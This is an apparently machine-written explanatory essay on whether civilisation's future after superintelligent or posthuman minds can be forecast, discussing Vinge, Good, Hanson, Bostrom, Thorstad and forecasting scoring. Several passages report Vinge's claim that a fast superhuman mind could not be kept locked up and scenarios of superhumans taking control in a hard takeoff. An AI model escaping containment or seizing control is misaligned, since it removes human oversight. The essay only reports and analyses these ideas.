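# Posthuman minds and whether the future of civilisation can still be forecast

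## What does it mean to call the future after a posthuman mind unforecastable?

A posthuman mind is one that comes from human activity, through biology or technology, and either differs in kind from human minds or greatly exceeds them. A person whose parents had altered her genes might have one, as might a computer program or a copy of somebody's brain running on a machine. Most of the discussion is about superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

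Some writers hold that nobody can predict what society or civilisation will be like once a posthuman mind exists. The best-known version of this claim is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge calls the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a "singularity", a point where "our models must be discarded". The philosopher David Roden has since given the most developed philosophical version.

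How startling this claim is depends on how much of the future it covers. Nobody in 1900 could have described the year 2000 in any detail, but many things about it could have been safely predicted, for instance that people would still trade and quarrel over territory. So it helps to settle what kind of mind the claim concerns, what counts as a forecast, and which facts about the later world are supposed to be unpredictable.

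### Three meanings of "posthumanism"

The word "posthumanism" covers at least three positions, and only one of them is about new kinds of mind.

Critical posthumanism is a school in the humanities that criticises the humanist picture of "man" as a unified, rational, self-governing subject who stands apart from his tools and surroundings. *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010) names Katherine Hayles, Donna Haraway and Cary Wolfe as members. Hayles uses "posthuman" to mean the end of an idea of the human that only ever suited people with enough wealth and leisure to think of themselves as autonomous. Her claim could be true even if nothing ever succeeds humanity.

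Transhumanism is the ethical view that people can and should use technology to alter human nature where this would probably give most people better lives, for example through longer lifespans or better memory. A summary of Roden's terms published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) points out that this is still a kind of humanism, since transhumanists mostly want more of the traits that humanists already value.

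Speculative posthumanism, as Roden (2013) states it in *The Disconnection Thesis*, is the claim that descendants of present humans could stop being human as a result of technical change. He counts artificial intelligences, synthetic organisms and uploaded minds as descendants, and he does not claim that any of this would be good. Arguments about forecasting concern this thesis.

Roden also deliberately writes "alteration" where others write "enhancement". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond anything a current human could reach without new technology. Roden thinks this leaves out some cases. He imagines people who share a rich but wordless medium of thought, stop needing language, and eventually lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express. Because they have gained one capacity and lost another, it's hard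 to say whether they are smarter than us, but they are certainly stranger. This matters for forecasting because a mind could baffle us by being cleverer or by being alien, and an argument about cleverer minds may not apply to alien ones.

Critical posthumanists raise one objection to the whole topic, which is that people have always absorbed tools into their thinking, from written numerals to computer networks. The philosopher Andy Clark concludes that anyone who appreciates this will stop believing in a posthuman future, because wired humans only continue the same process. Roden accepts much of the premise but thinks a posthuman future is still possible. He seems right, since the fact that tools have remade human minds before doesn't show that they could never remake them into something else.

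### Where "singularity" comes from

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes a passage on "singular points" by the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Maxwell pictured someone on a watershed, physical or moral, where an imperceptible nudge decides which of two valleys he will descend into. Prediction is impossible there because the outcome depends on causes too small to observe, so this kind of unpredictability does not require a superior mind.

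The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. People often cite this sentence as the origin of the idea, but it doesn't mention a superhuman mind, as Vinge himself noticed, and it concerns whether human affairs could continue, not whether anyone could forecast what replaced them.

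In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to run on vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought that his own theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. But he did not try to predict how the later machines would work, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

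Vinge joined Good's runaway to von Neumann's word. The word has caused trouble ever since, partly because it sounds as if something must become infinite. Some models of growth do have that property. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and suppose that it grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. If φ = 1, growth is exponential, which is fast but finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. (For φ = 2 and a starting stock X₀, that happens at time 1/(gX₀).)

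Such an equation can be useful even to people who don't believe in infinite knowledge. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that it may fit the facts well for a while and then stop applying, because some factor outside the model takes over near the critical date. That failure would leave open whether some other equation would work after that date. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, similarly explained that he used the word "singularity" for a place where some regularity disappears, and that nothing there need become infinite.

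Sandberg counted nine meanings of the word "singularity", among them self-improving technology, a crisis of excessive complexity, and a shift to new forms of organisation. In the late 1990s he had listed only three. "Transcension" was the change of humans into something completely different and unknowable. The "inflexion point" was the moment when progress begins to slow after the steep part of an S-shaped curve. The "prediction horizon" was the date after which people today can't predict or understand much, because things get too weird. Sandberg thought transcension the most dangerous of these ideas, because discussions of it so often ended with the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards.

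Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, divided the field differently in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and an ambitious "strong" one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive |
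| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future far weirder than most science fiction | To know what a smarter mind would do, you must be as smart yourself, so the future after it is "absolutely unpredictable" |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | The loop runs away, and quickly produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

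The core claims support each other, but the strong claims mostly contradict each other, and Yudkowsky was annoyed to find people forgetting this. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction that the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. So a person can believe firmly in "the singularity" and also believe that its date, or even its aftermath, can be forecast.

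### What counts as a forecast

Von Neumann was a keen forecaster. Ulam says that most of his guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely, almost at once, and he was wrong. Ulam wondered whether too much game theory had given von Neumann too rational a view of history. That may be so, but we can't tell from this story how bad the mistake was, because "extremely likely" could mean 80% or 99%, and "almost at once" could mean one year or ten.

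A forecast, in the strict sense, is a probability given to a stated outcome by a stated date, so that somebody can score it later. For example, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes a question, dated July 1, 2026, about whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The figure that the Office for National Statistics releases on August 13 settles the question. The claim that "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue" has no date and no rule for settling it.

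The usual score is due to the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common modern form, you take the probability p, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives as the baseline. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. Any probability above 50% on something that fails to happen scores worse than 0.25, so on that one question a coin would have beaten him. (One question is very little evidence about a forecaster, of course.)

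Brier chose this formula because forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by announcing what they believe. Suppose you believe the chance of rain is q but announce p. Your expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Your announcement doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if you announce q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% but announces 100% to look decisive raises her expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

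Calibration is a separate quality, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 80%, it rains about 80% of the time. Brier checked a series of 85 rain forecasts and found that when the stated probability was 80% or more, rain came only about half the time. Those forecasters were overconfident at the top of the scale, although rain did become more common as their stated probabilities rose. A person who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and says 30% every morning, may be perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasters with useful knowledge should do better than that baseline. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, with rain on three days, the forecasters scored about 0.10 on the modern scale, where lower is better, against 0.21 for a constant 30%.

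Researchers now use questions like these to compare people with machines, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best AI systems about level with elite human forecasters. These questions are about a world that humans still run.

### What exactly would be out of reach?

At least four different things might be unforecastable after a posthuman mind appears, and people slide between them.

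One thing that might be unforecastable is the mind's particular actions. The Event Horizon argument applies best here. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play at Deep Blue's level.

The results of those actions can be easier to predict than the actions themselves. A spectator who can't guess any of the computer's moves may still be quite sure that it will beat the local club champion. But results can also be harder to predict. Roden worries that we could neither understand posthuman thoughts nor anticipate the transforming effects of posthuman technology, and the worry about technology would remain even if somebody explained the thoughts to us.

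Roden suggests that posthumans might have experiences so unlike ours that we couldn't envisage living such a life, or judge whether it was worth living. This may well be true, but it isn't a failure of forecasting in Brier's sense, because there will never be a recorded outcome to score a forecast against.

The last kind of forecast is about the shape of society, such as whether humans survive, who holds power, how large the economy is, and whether there are many competing agents or just one. A traffic engineer can forecast the morning rush without knowing where any given driver is going, and it is conceivable that a posthuman society could be forecast in a similar way. Roden borrows an example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for anyone with a personal consciousness to keep up, and a log of bids and requests replaces first-person experience.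 The agents grind up inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. Stross could stipulate whatever he wanted, but the world he describes is coherent, and a reader can follow its economy without knowing what it is like to be part of it, if it is like anything.

Even if we can't predict a posthuman mind's next move or know its feelings, it takes a further argument to show that we can't forecast the future of civilisation, and that argument is often missing.

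### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong unforecastability claim is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after a posthuman mind appears. The weak unforecastability claim is that forecasting such a world is much harder than forecasting the future was in the past, but not impossible.

Suppose well-informed people answer a thousand dated questions about the world fifty years after the first posthuman mind. If the strong claim is true, they should expect to score no better than people who know nothing relevant. If the weak claim is true, they should score better than those people, but by a smaller margin than on ordinary fifty-year questions. Nobody can collect these scores in time to use them, so both sides have to rely on argument and indirect evidence. The strong claim is harder to defend because it covers every question about the later world, and one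 broad class of questions on which knowledge helps would refute it.

Calling the future after a posthuman mind unforecastable is also awkward for the people most drawn to the idea. If nobody can know anything useful about that future, then nobody can know that it will be weird, fast-changing or under posthuman control, since those are forecasts too.

Authors often leave unclear which claim they mean. Yudkowsky's statement of the Event Horizon school uses the phrase "absolutely unpredictable", which is the strong claim without hedging. Vinge's 2005 slides make the weak claim, describing what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". His 1993 remark about discarding our models fits either claim, because a person who discards an old model may or may not have a new one to replace it.

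Some definitions of the singularity include the strong claim. Roden reads Vinge's singularity as resembling Immanuel Kant's "thing-in-itself", the reality that lies beyond any possible human experience. No future we could anticipate would count as a post-singularity future, just as nothing we could represent to ourselves would count as a thing-in-itself. On that reading, a post-singularity future is unforecastable by definition, and the interesting question is whether creating a posthuman mind would bring about a singularity at all. It is less confusing to define the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and then ask how much anyone could know about what follows.

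Roden argues that people whose technology might produce posthumans have a duty to weigh the outcomes but may be unable to. If the strong claim is true, they have no grounds for expecting one course of action to turn out better than another. If only the weak claim is true, they must make an important decision with poor information, as people have done before.

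## What did Vinge argue, and how far did he hold to it under criticism?

Vinge gave his paper at a NASA symposium in March 1993, and the *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), that winter. It is a short and speculative piece, and he never sets out the argument in steps. In order, the steps are roughly these:

1. Within a few decades, technology will produce minds of greater than human intelligence. They might be computers, networks of computers and their users, people closely linked to machines, or people with biologically improved brains.
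2. Such minds will speed up progress, and will also build still greater minds, at shorter and shorter intervals.
3. The greater minds will be "strongly" superhuman, which means better than ours in kind and not just faster.
4. Strongly superhuman minds will copy, merge and resize themselves, so the ideas with which we describe people won't fit them.
5. We will therefore have to discard our models of the world, and what comes next will be unknown to us.

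Vinge used an analogy to support his claim that progress would speed up. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection, which tests each change by letting creatures live or die. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as radical as the one that separated humans from the lower animals. He expected runaway progress, possibly "in the blink of an eye". He didn't estimate how much a given gain in intelligence would speed up progress, and critics later pressed him on this.

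Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman", and argued that nobody could keep even this kind of mind locked up. If you were a prisoner in your own house and your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, one week for them would be about 19,000 years for you, and you would surely think of a way out.

Strong superhumanity is harder to describe, and Vinge mostly explained it using the example of a dog. He asked whether a dog that thought extremely fast would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of "doggy living", and he clearly expected the answer to be no. In the NASA version, he added in brackets that we might see something different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

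The dog is a good example, but it also weakens the case for a runaway. If speed alone can't turn a dog's mind into a human one, it may not turn a human-level machine into something strongly superhuman either. Somebody would also have to redesign the machine's mind, which might be very hard. The philosopher Max More later used the dog example to make much the same objection to Vinge. He argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have a limited imagination and would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

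The strangest claim in Vinge's essay is about the self. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing. He asked what happens when such minds can copy and merge pieces of ego, and when self-awareness can grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He wrote that our idea of good and evil assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only thin channels between them. If a man commits a fraud, copies himself, and merges some of the copies with other people, it isn't clear whom a court should punish or what counts as one person.

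This claim matters a lot for forecasting because it could be true even if change were slow, but it isn't enough to establish Vinge's conclusion that we must discard our models in general. It would undermine models that treat people as their basic units, such as models of elections or wages, but not a model of how much sunlight reaches the Earth. Vinge also needs the premise that nearly every useful model depends on stable selves, and he never argues for it.

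Vinge also kept making forecasts. He wrote that the later world would have extremely fast networks and plenty of work for minds of about human ability, such as running devices or serving as components of greater minds. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals, and others might be so single-minded that we would put them in a mental hospital. He thought that thinking about strong superhumanity would give us the "best guesses" about this world. Someone who accepted the strong unforecastability claim would have no reason to call any guess better than another.

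### The novelists' wall

Vinge, who also wrote science fiction, drew on the experience of writers in the genre as evidence that the future was already getting harder to foresee. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, and he reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to posthumans.

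In notes written in 2003 for a later reprint of *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) remarked that writers had various tricks for denying that superhuman machines were possible, or for keeping them out of the plot. His own fiction uses one such trick, a region of space called the Slow Zone, where technology stops improving after a few hundred years so that recognisable people can go on having adventures.

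The wall may well be real for novelists, but they need far more than forecasters do: scenes, motives and somebody for the reader to care about. Damien Sullivan, who took part in a 1998 debate on the essay, pointed out that people might dissolve into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities, leaving a novelist with nothing to write about, while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national output.

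Vinge did ask what would happen a month or two after the singularity, or a day or two. He answered that he had only analogies, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind. This is a single case, and we know it from the winners' side, but it suggests that the newcomers would spread quickly and that the fate of the older species would come to depend on what the newcomers wanted. For a sense of how bad things could get, Vinge told his readers to think of the different ways we relate to animals. The analogy is a poor model, with no dates or odds, but a person with a poor model is in the position that the weak claim describes.

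### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought that people constantly talked about the singularity but hardly examined it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, a list that included himself and Good. Thirteen commented, but Good did not. Vinge replied to them all, and from September 6 to 20 anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

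In Vinge's earlier conversations, people had usually objected that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one. Most of these commentators readily accepted that such a mind could be built. They most often attacked the claim that the world afterwards would be unknowable.

Bostrom separated three things that people called "the singularity": Verticality, technical change so fast that its graph looks vertical; Superintelligence, the creation of minds greater than ours; and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom argued that Verticality and Superintelligence could both be true while Unpredictability was false, and he seems right. An explosion is very fast, but engineers can still predict the size of the crater. The chess spectator's confidence in Deep Blue is a similar example for superior minds.

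Bostrom also stressed that if the strong claim (Unpredictability) were true, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. He thought we could predict a few things, partly from the values that people give the first posthuman minds.

The physicist Michael Nielsen divided the idea differently, into three hypotheses that he thought Vinge needed:

| Hypothesis | What it claims | Nielsen's view |
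|---|---|---|
| Dominant AI | Within a few decades, AI will dominate every area where human superiority has mattered | Highly questionable |
| Incomprehensibility | If dominant AI arises, we can't make predictions beyond that point | Far too pessimistic |
| Defeatist | New technology will enable anything that physics allows, so prediction is pointless | Far too pessimistic |

Nielsen questioned whether superhuman intelligences would dominate. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, or may not be able to, and noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president. He also compared humans with bacteria, which both have a fair claim to dominate the Earth and mostly want different things from it. Vinge liked this comparison and agreed that humans and superhumans might share the same territory. He even agreed that we might mistake a superhuman intelligence for a force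 of nature.

Nielsen's most useful contribution was to define prediction as not giving every possible future the same probability. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good grounds for thinking it very likely. By this standard, we can predict something about a world with dominant AI if we can rule out some possibilities, and Nielsen thought the laws of physics already let us do so.

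Nielsen's standard is a bit too easy to meet, since anyone can assign unequal probabilities at random. A forecaster also has to score better than a person who knows nothing relevant. Nielsen himself wasn't sure we could say much about social, political and economic institutions, because they are hard enough to forecast in our present society. His case against the strong claim is good, but it leaves open whether anyone can forecast what most of us would want to know.

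Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for many clever people who would otherwise have thought about the later world. He quoted Sandberg, who had compared its use to the way believers end a discussion by invoking the will of God. Hanson added that Vinge's fans regularly scolded others for attempting such analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them.

One exchange gives some evidence of how those fans behaved. In July 1998 Hanson accused two members of the Extropians list of holding that we can't know anything about the later world and so shouldn't try. One of them, Clemmensen (1998), replied in *Re: The Singularity* that a paper of Hanson's was well reasoned but that its assumptions about the structure and motives of a superintelligence had no support. Hanson could have answered this ordinary criticism by defending his assumptions, so on this occasion, at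 least, inquiry doesn't seem to have ended.

### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge began his replies by reducing his position to two claims. He argued that superhuman intelligence looked like "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued for another few years, and that such intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

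This is the weak claim, or very close to it. In his answer to Hanson, Vinge called it the "mild form" and said he still found it very credible. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in a general way. But he said his intuition still made him support the strong version. He added that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, more and more plausible.

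Vinge was prepared to defend the weak claim, but he held the strong claim as a hunch, which nobody else can check and in which he was losing confidence. He also acknowledged that several of his reasons for the strong claim rested on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on analogies with distributed computer systems. This is an odd basis for the strong claim, because if we can say that superhumans would resemble distributed systems, we already know something about them.

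The level-headed view started from the observation that most human thinking happens outside awareness. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no greater than a human mind, but would sit on top of an enormously more capable unconscious. Such a being would be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It might be as bad at explaining its hunches as we are at explaining ours, but it doesn't sound unknowable.

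Vinge said, without rebuking anybody, that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition was slow, it was "a matter of life and death" that people do so. He also attached a 1996 essay describing a posthuman world with billions of linked minds. He wrote in it that this world is beyond human knowing, because its major players will be like gods, but he described it anyway. Competition would resemble the way bacteria swap genes, with the losers continuing to take part. Large minds would form to work on a hard problem and later break up into smaller ones. He offered all this, with a smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability".

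Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity* on September 7 that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". He found it hard to object to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable". The central issue for him was now timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine if they kept improving their technology for a billion years, but he took Vinge to be suggesting that this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

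Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. If progress is measured by economic growth, this claim has two problems. Growth accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, although human brains ran no faster. Over the twentieth century computers became far faster, but growth hardly accelerated. Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. This is a reasonable answer, but it turns the speed-up into a prediction about what happens past some threshold, with no past cases to support it.

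Hanson didn't get the defence he wanted, and according to Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, he was ready to settle for a consensus that Vinge "hasn't supported his vision with a coherent analysis". Yudkowsky protested that Vinge was busy, and that an analysis by a supporter should count too. But Yudkowsky had already conceded that Vinge's statements needed a specific model with assumptions people could challenge, and Hanson (1998) quoted that concession in a post of the same title.

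On September 16 Vinge repeated his two claims and added that they left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. Hanson gave in with the words "O.K. Uncle" and now took "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. This seems a little unfair, since "qualitatively less understandable" is a stronger claim than "big", but Hanson was right that Vinge had offered very little argument about speed.

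Vinge didn't settle on the milder wording afterwards. In a 1997 interview quoted in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he had called the coming change "unknowable in a different way" from past technical change. He made only the weak claim in his 2005 slides. But in an interview for Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, about a decade after the exchange, he said that events beyond the singularity were as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. Brand's *Vernor Vinge*, a summary of a talk about futures without a singularity, reports that he still thought a singularity the most likely outcome, with its far side unknowable. He was more consistent about whether the singularity would happen at all, treating it in both interviews as a plausible scenario that might never come about.

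### Would the change be fast?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against the idea that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the accelerating growth.

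He thinks the claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model of Bostrom's, it grows a thousandfold in under eighteen months. The model is simple:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, so intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. If a system does its own design work, optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, the rate is then proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. If recalcitrance rises in proportion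 to I, intelligence grows by only the same amount each year. The pattern of growth therefore depends mainly on whether improvements get easier or harder to find.

Thorstad argues that improvements get harder to find, much as fishing gets harder once you have caught the fish that bite easily. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but only by spending vastly more, because the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

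The chip example can also be used against Thorstad. The doublings continued for those four decades because the industry kept adding researchers. If AI systems could do the research, better hardware would mean more researchers, and research effort might grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad replies that the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether effort or difficulty would grow faster.

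His argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If you can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, however clever their designs.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Vinge had joked about the same possibility in his "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the effectiveness of software rises with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of that power adds the same amount. In his 2003 notes he called the failure to master complex software the strongest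 argument against a singularity.

However, progress that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad rightly asks believers in an intelligence explosion to say what they are measuring, but his own evidence also depends on the choice of measure.

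Thorstad has shown that Bostrom and David Chalmers, the leading philosophical defenders of an intelligence explosion, needed much better evidence for such rapid and sustained growth than they gave. He doesn't claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible. The speed of the change is still an open question, and the weak claim depends on it more than Vinge's wording suggests.

Vinge's 2003 notes distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which superhumans gain control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that lasts decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought a soft takeoff would be much easier to plan for. It would also be easier to forecast, because people could make predictions about the next five years, score them, and repair their models a piece at a time instead of throwing them all out. Thorstad notes that slower change would also give rival projects time to compete and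 the public time to react. Ten years after the first posthuman mind, much of the world might still run on institutions we know how to study.

Slow change wouldn't make forecasts about the far future reliable. If minds eventually copy and merge themselves, our idea of a person will no longer apply, whether this takes a week or three centuries, and Hanson himself accepted that the distant future could be very hard to picture. But a soft takeoff would delay the worst of the difficulty until after the first few decades, which people alive today have the best chance of influencing.

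## Could humans understand a mind very unlike their own?

Vinge's best-known argument that superhuman minds would baffle us compares Mark Twain with a goldfish. In the 1997 interview that More quotes, Vinge imagines bringing Twain to the present in a time machine. Someone could explain the modern world to Twain in a day or two, and Vinge thinks he would love it. A goldfish on the same tour would remain "permanently clueless". People could understand past technical changes once they were explained, but Vinge argues that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as the modern world is to a goldfish.

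The argument has roughly these steps:

1. A goldfish can't understand human affairs, however patiently we explain them.
2. Superhuman minds would stand to us as we stand to goldfish.
3. So we couldn't understand the affairs of superhuman minds.
4. We can't forecast what we can't understand.

Most critics have attacked the comparison between us and goldfish, because the story gives no reason for it. But the step from understanding to forecasting needs support too. The story is about who can follow an explanation of events afterwards, and someone who can do that may still be unable to predict them. Mark Twain, who died in 1910, could have understood 1997 if someone had shown it to him, but he couldn't have forecast most of it.

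### A ladder or a threshold

Hanson replied in 1998 that the goldfish story ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that no creature can understand one far above it. He thought this ignored what we know about minds. Goldfish don't understand us because they apparently can't grasp anything abstract. Humans can, probably because our ancestors acquired general language, perhaps to keep track of who said what about whom in large tribes. Theories of logic and computation similarly distinguish narrow systems from general ones, which can express a very wide range of claims. Hanson thought a mind that is general in this sense can understand the overall nature of a far more capable mind, provided it knows enough about minds.

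Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, suggested using our existing concepts to imagine "a zoo of possible minds", then working out when each kind would become feasible and which kinds would win out in competition. If superhumans were incomprehensible, this work would be futile, because it would miss the most important concepts. Hanson mentioned that older researchers complain about each new generation reinventing the same ideas under new names. A believer in incomprehensible minds would have to explain this by saying that the important ideas are beyond us, which Hanson clearly found hard to believe. But the reinvention is weak evidence either way. Researchers might keep returning to the same ideas because they have found most of what there is to find, or because they have reached the limits of human imagination.

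Hanson also claimed that even some very stupid computer systems could understand almost anything, if people explained it in enough detail. He cited CYC, a huge hand-built store of common-sense facts, as a system that needed less explaining than most. This claim uses the word "understand" loosely. His example of quantum computers is better, since people had learned a great deal about these strange machines after only a few years of serious thought.

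The difficulty with the threshold argument is that we know of only one such threshold, and we are above it. There might be another one above us, and we might not notice what we lack, just as a goldfish doesn't notice that it lacks abstract thought.

Vinge's intuition was that higher technologies might allow styles of thinking "radically different from ours". Hanson quoted that phrase back to him and accepted the possibility. In a later post, Vinge compared the coming change to the growth of a four-celled embryo into a child, which it seems inadequate to describe as mere enhancement.

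Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk, suggested that the best precedent might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago. He thought the coming decades could bring as much variety in kinds of mind, unless the first minds to arrive blocked the others.

This is a better argument than the one about the goldfish. Even if Hanson is right that we could understand any single strange mind by studying it for long enough, we would have trouble keeping up if thousands of new kinds appeared within a few decades.

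### What a universal machine can follow

Damien Sullivan gave the threshold argument a mathematical basis. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine, U, that can imitate every other computing machine. If you give U a description of a machine M and an input x, it produces whatever M would have produced:

U(⟨M⟩, x) = M(x)

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a universal Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. So can a person with unlimited time, patience and paper. If a superhuman mind is a computing system, a person could in principle work through every step of its thinking.

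Sullivan concluded that superhumans would differ from us in degree, as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from an older one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like that between any computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of such a gap above us. He suggested that dogs have a built-in sense of number but can't abstract beyond it. Similarly, a superhuman might find our most advanced theorems obvious because they were wired into its brain. It would have a head start in mathematics, but a broad-minded human with enough time could follow it.

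The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls humans "universal explainers", and argues that once a being can create explanations at all, only its speed and memory limit what it can understand. Technology can add to both. To Deutsch, the belief that some things are forever beyond human understanding is no better than belief in the supernatural. (He also denies that anyone can foresee knowledge that nobody has yet created, so he is no optimist about forecasting.)

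This argument doesn't show that someone who can carry out a procedure can also understand it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. People still argue about whether the whole system of man and book understands Chinese, but the man plainly doesn't. Someone who worked through a superhuman's thoughts by hand might not understand them either. To get from universal computation to universal understanding, Deutsch must also claim that everything has an explanation that humans can understand with help from their tools. This may be true, but Turing's theorem doesn't establish it.

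The gap between principle and practice is also enormous. Vinge noted in 2010 that computers had reached petaflop speeds, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person who did one operation a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to repeat one second of that work. People can use computers to go faster, but then the computer carries out the steps and the person sees only the result.

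Nielsen gave a mathematical example of the same gap. The Succinct Circuit Value problem can be solved with enough computation, but even modest cases need more time and memory than anyone will have. He meant this as a limit on superhuman machines, but it also applies to humans, who would reach it much sooner.

Even if humans could understand a superintelligence, they might do so too slowly. Another post in the 1998 thread *Re: The Singularity* compared a human studying a superintelligence to an 8086, a computer chip from the 1970s, trying to crack codes made by a far more advanced chip that changes them every day. The old chip might eventually crack each code, but by then the code would be out of date. The post still counted this as understanding. That seems fair, but understanding that comes so late doesn't help a forecaster.

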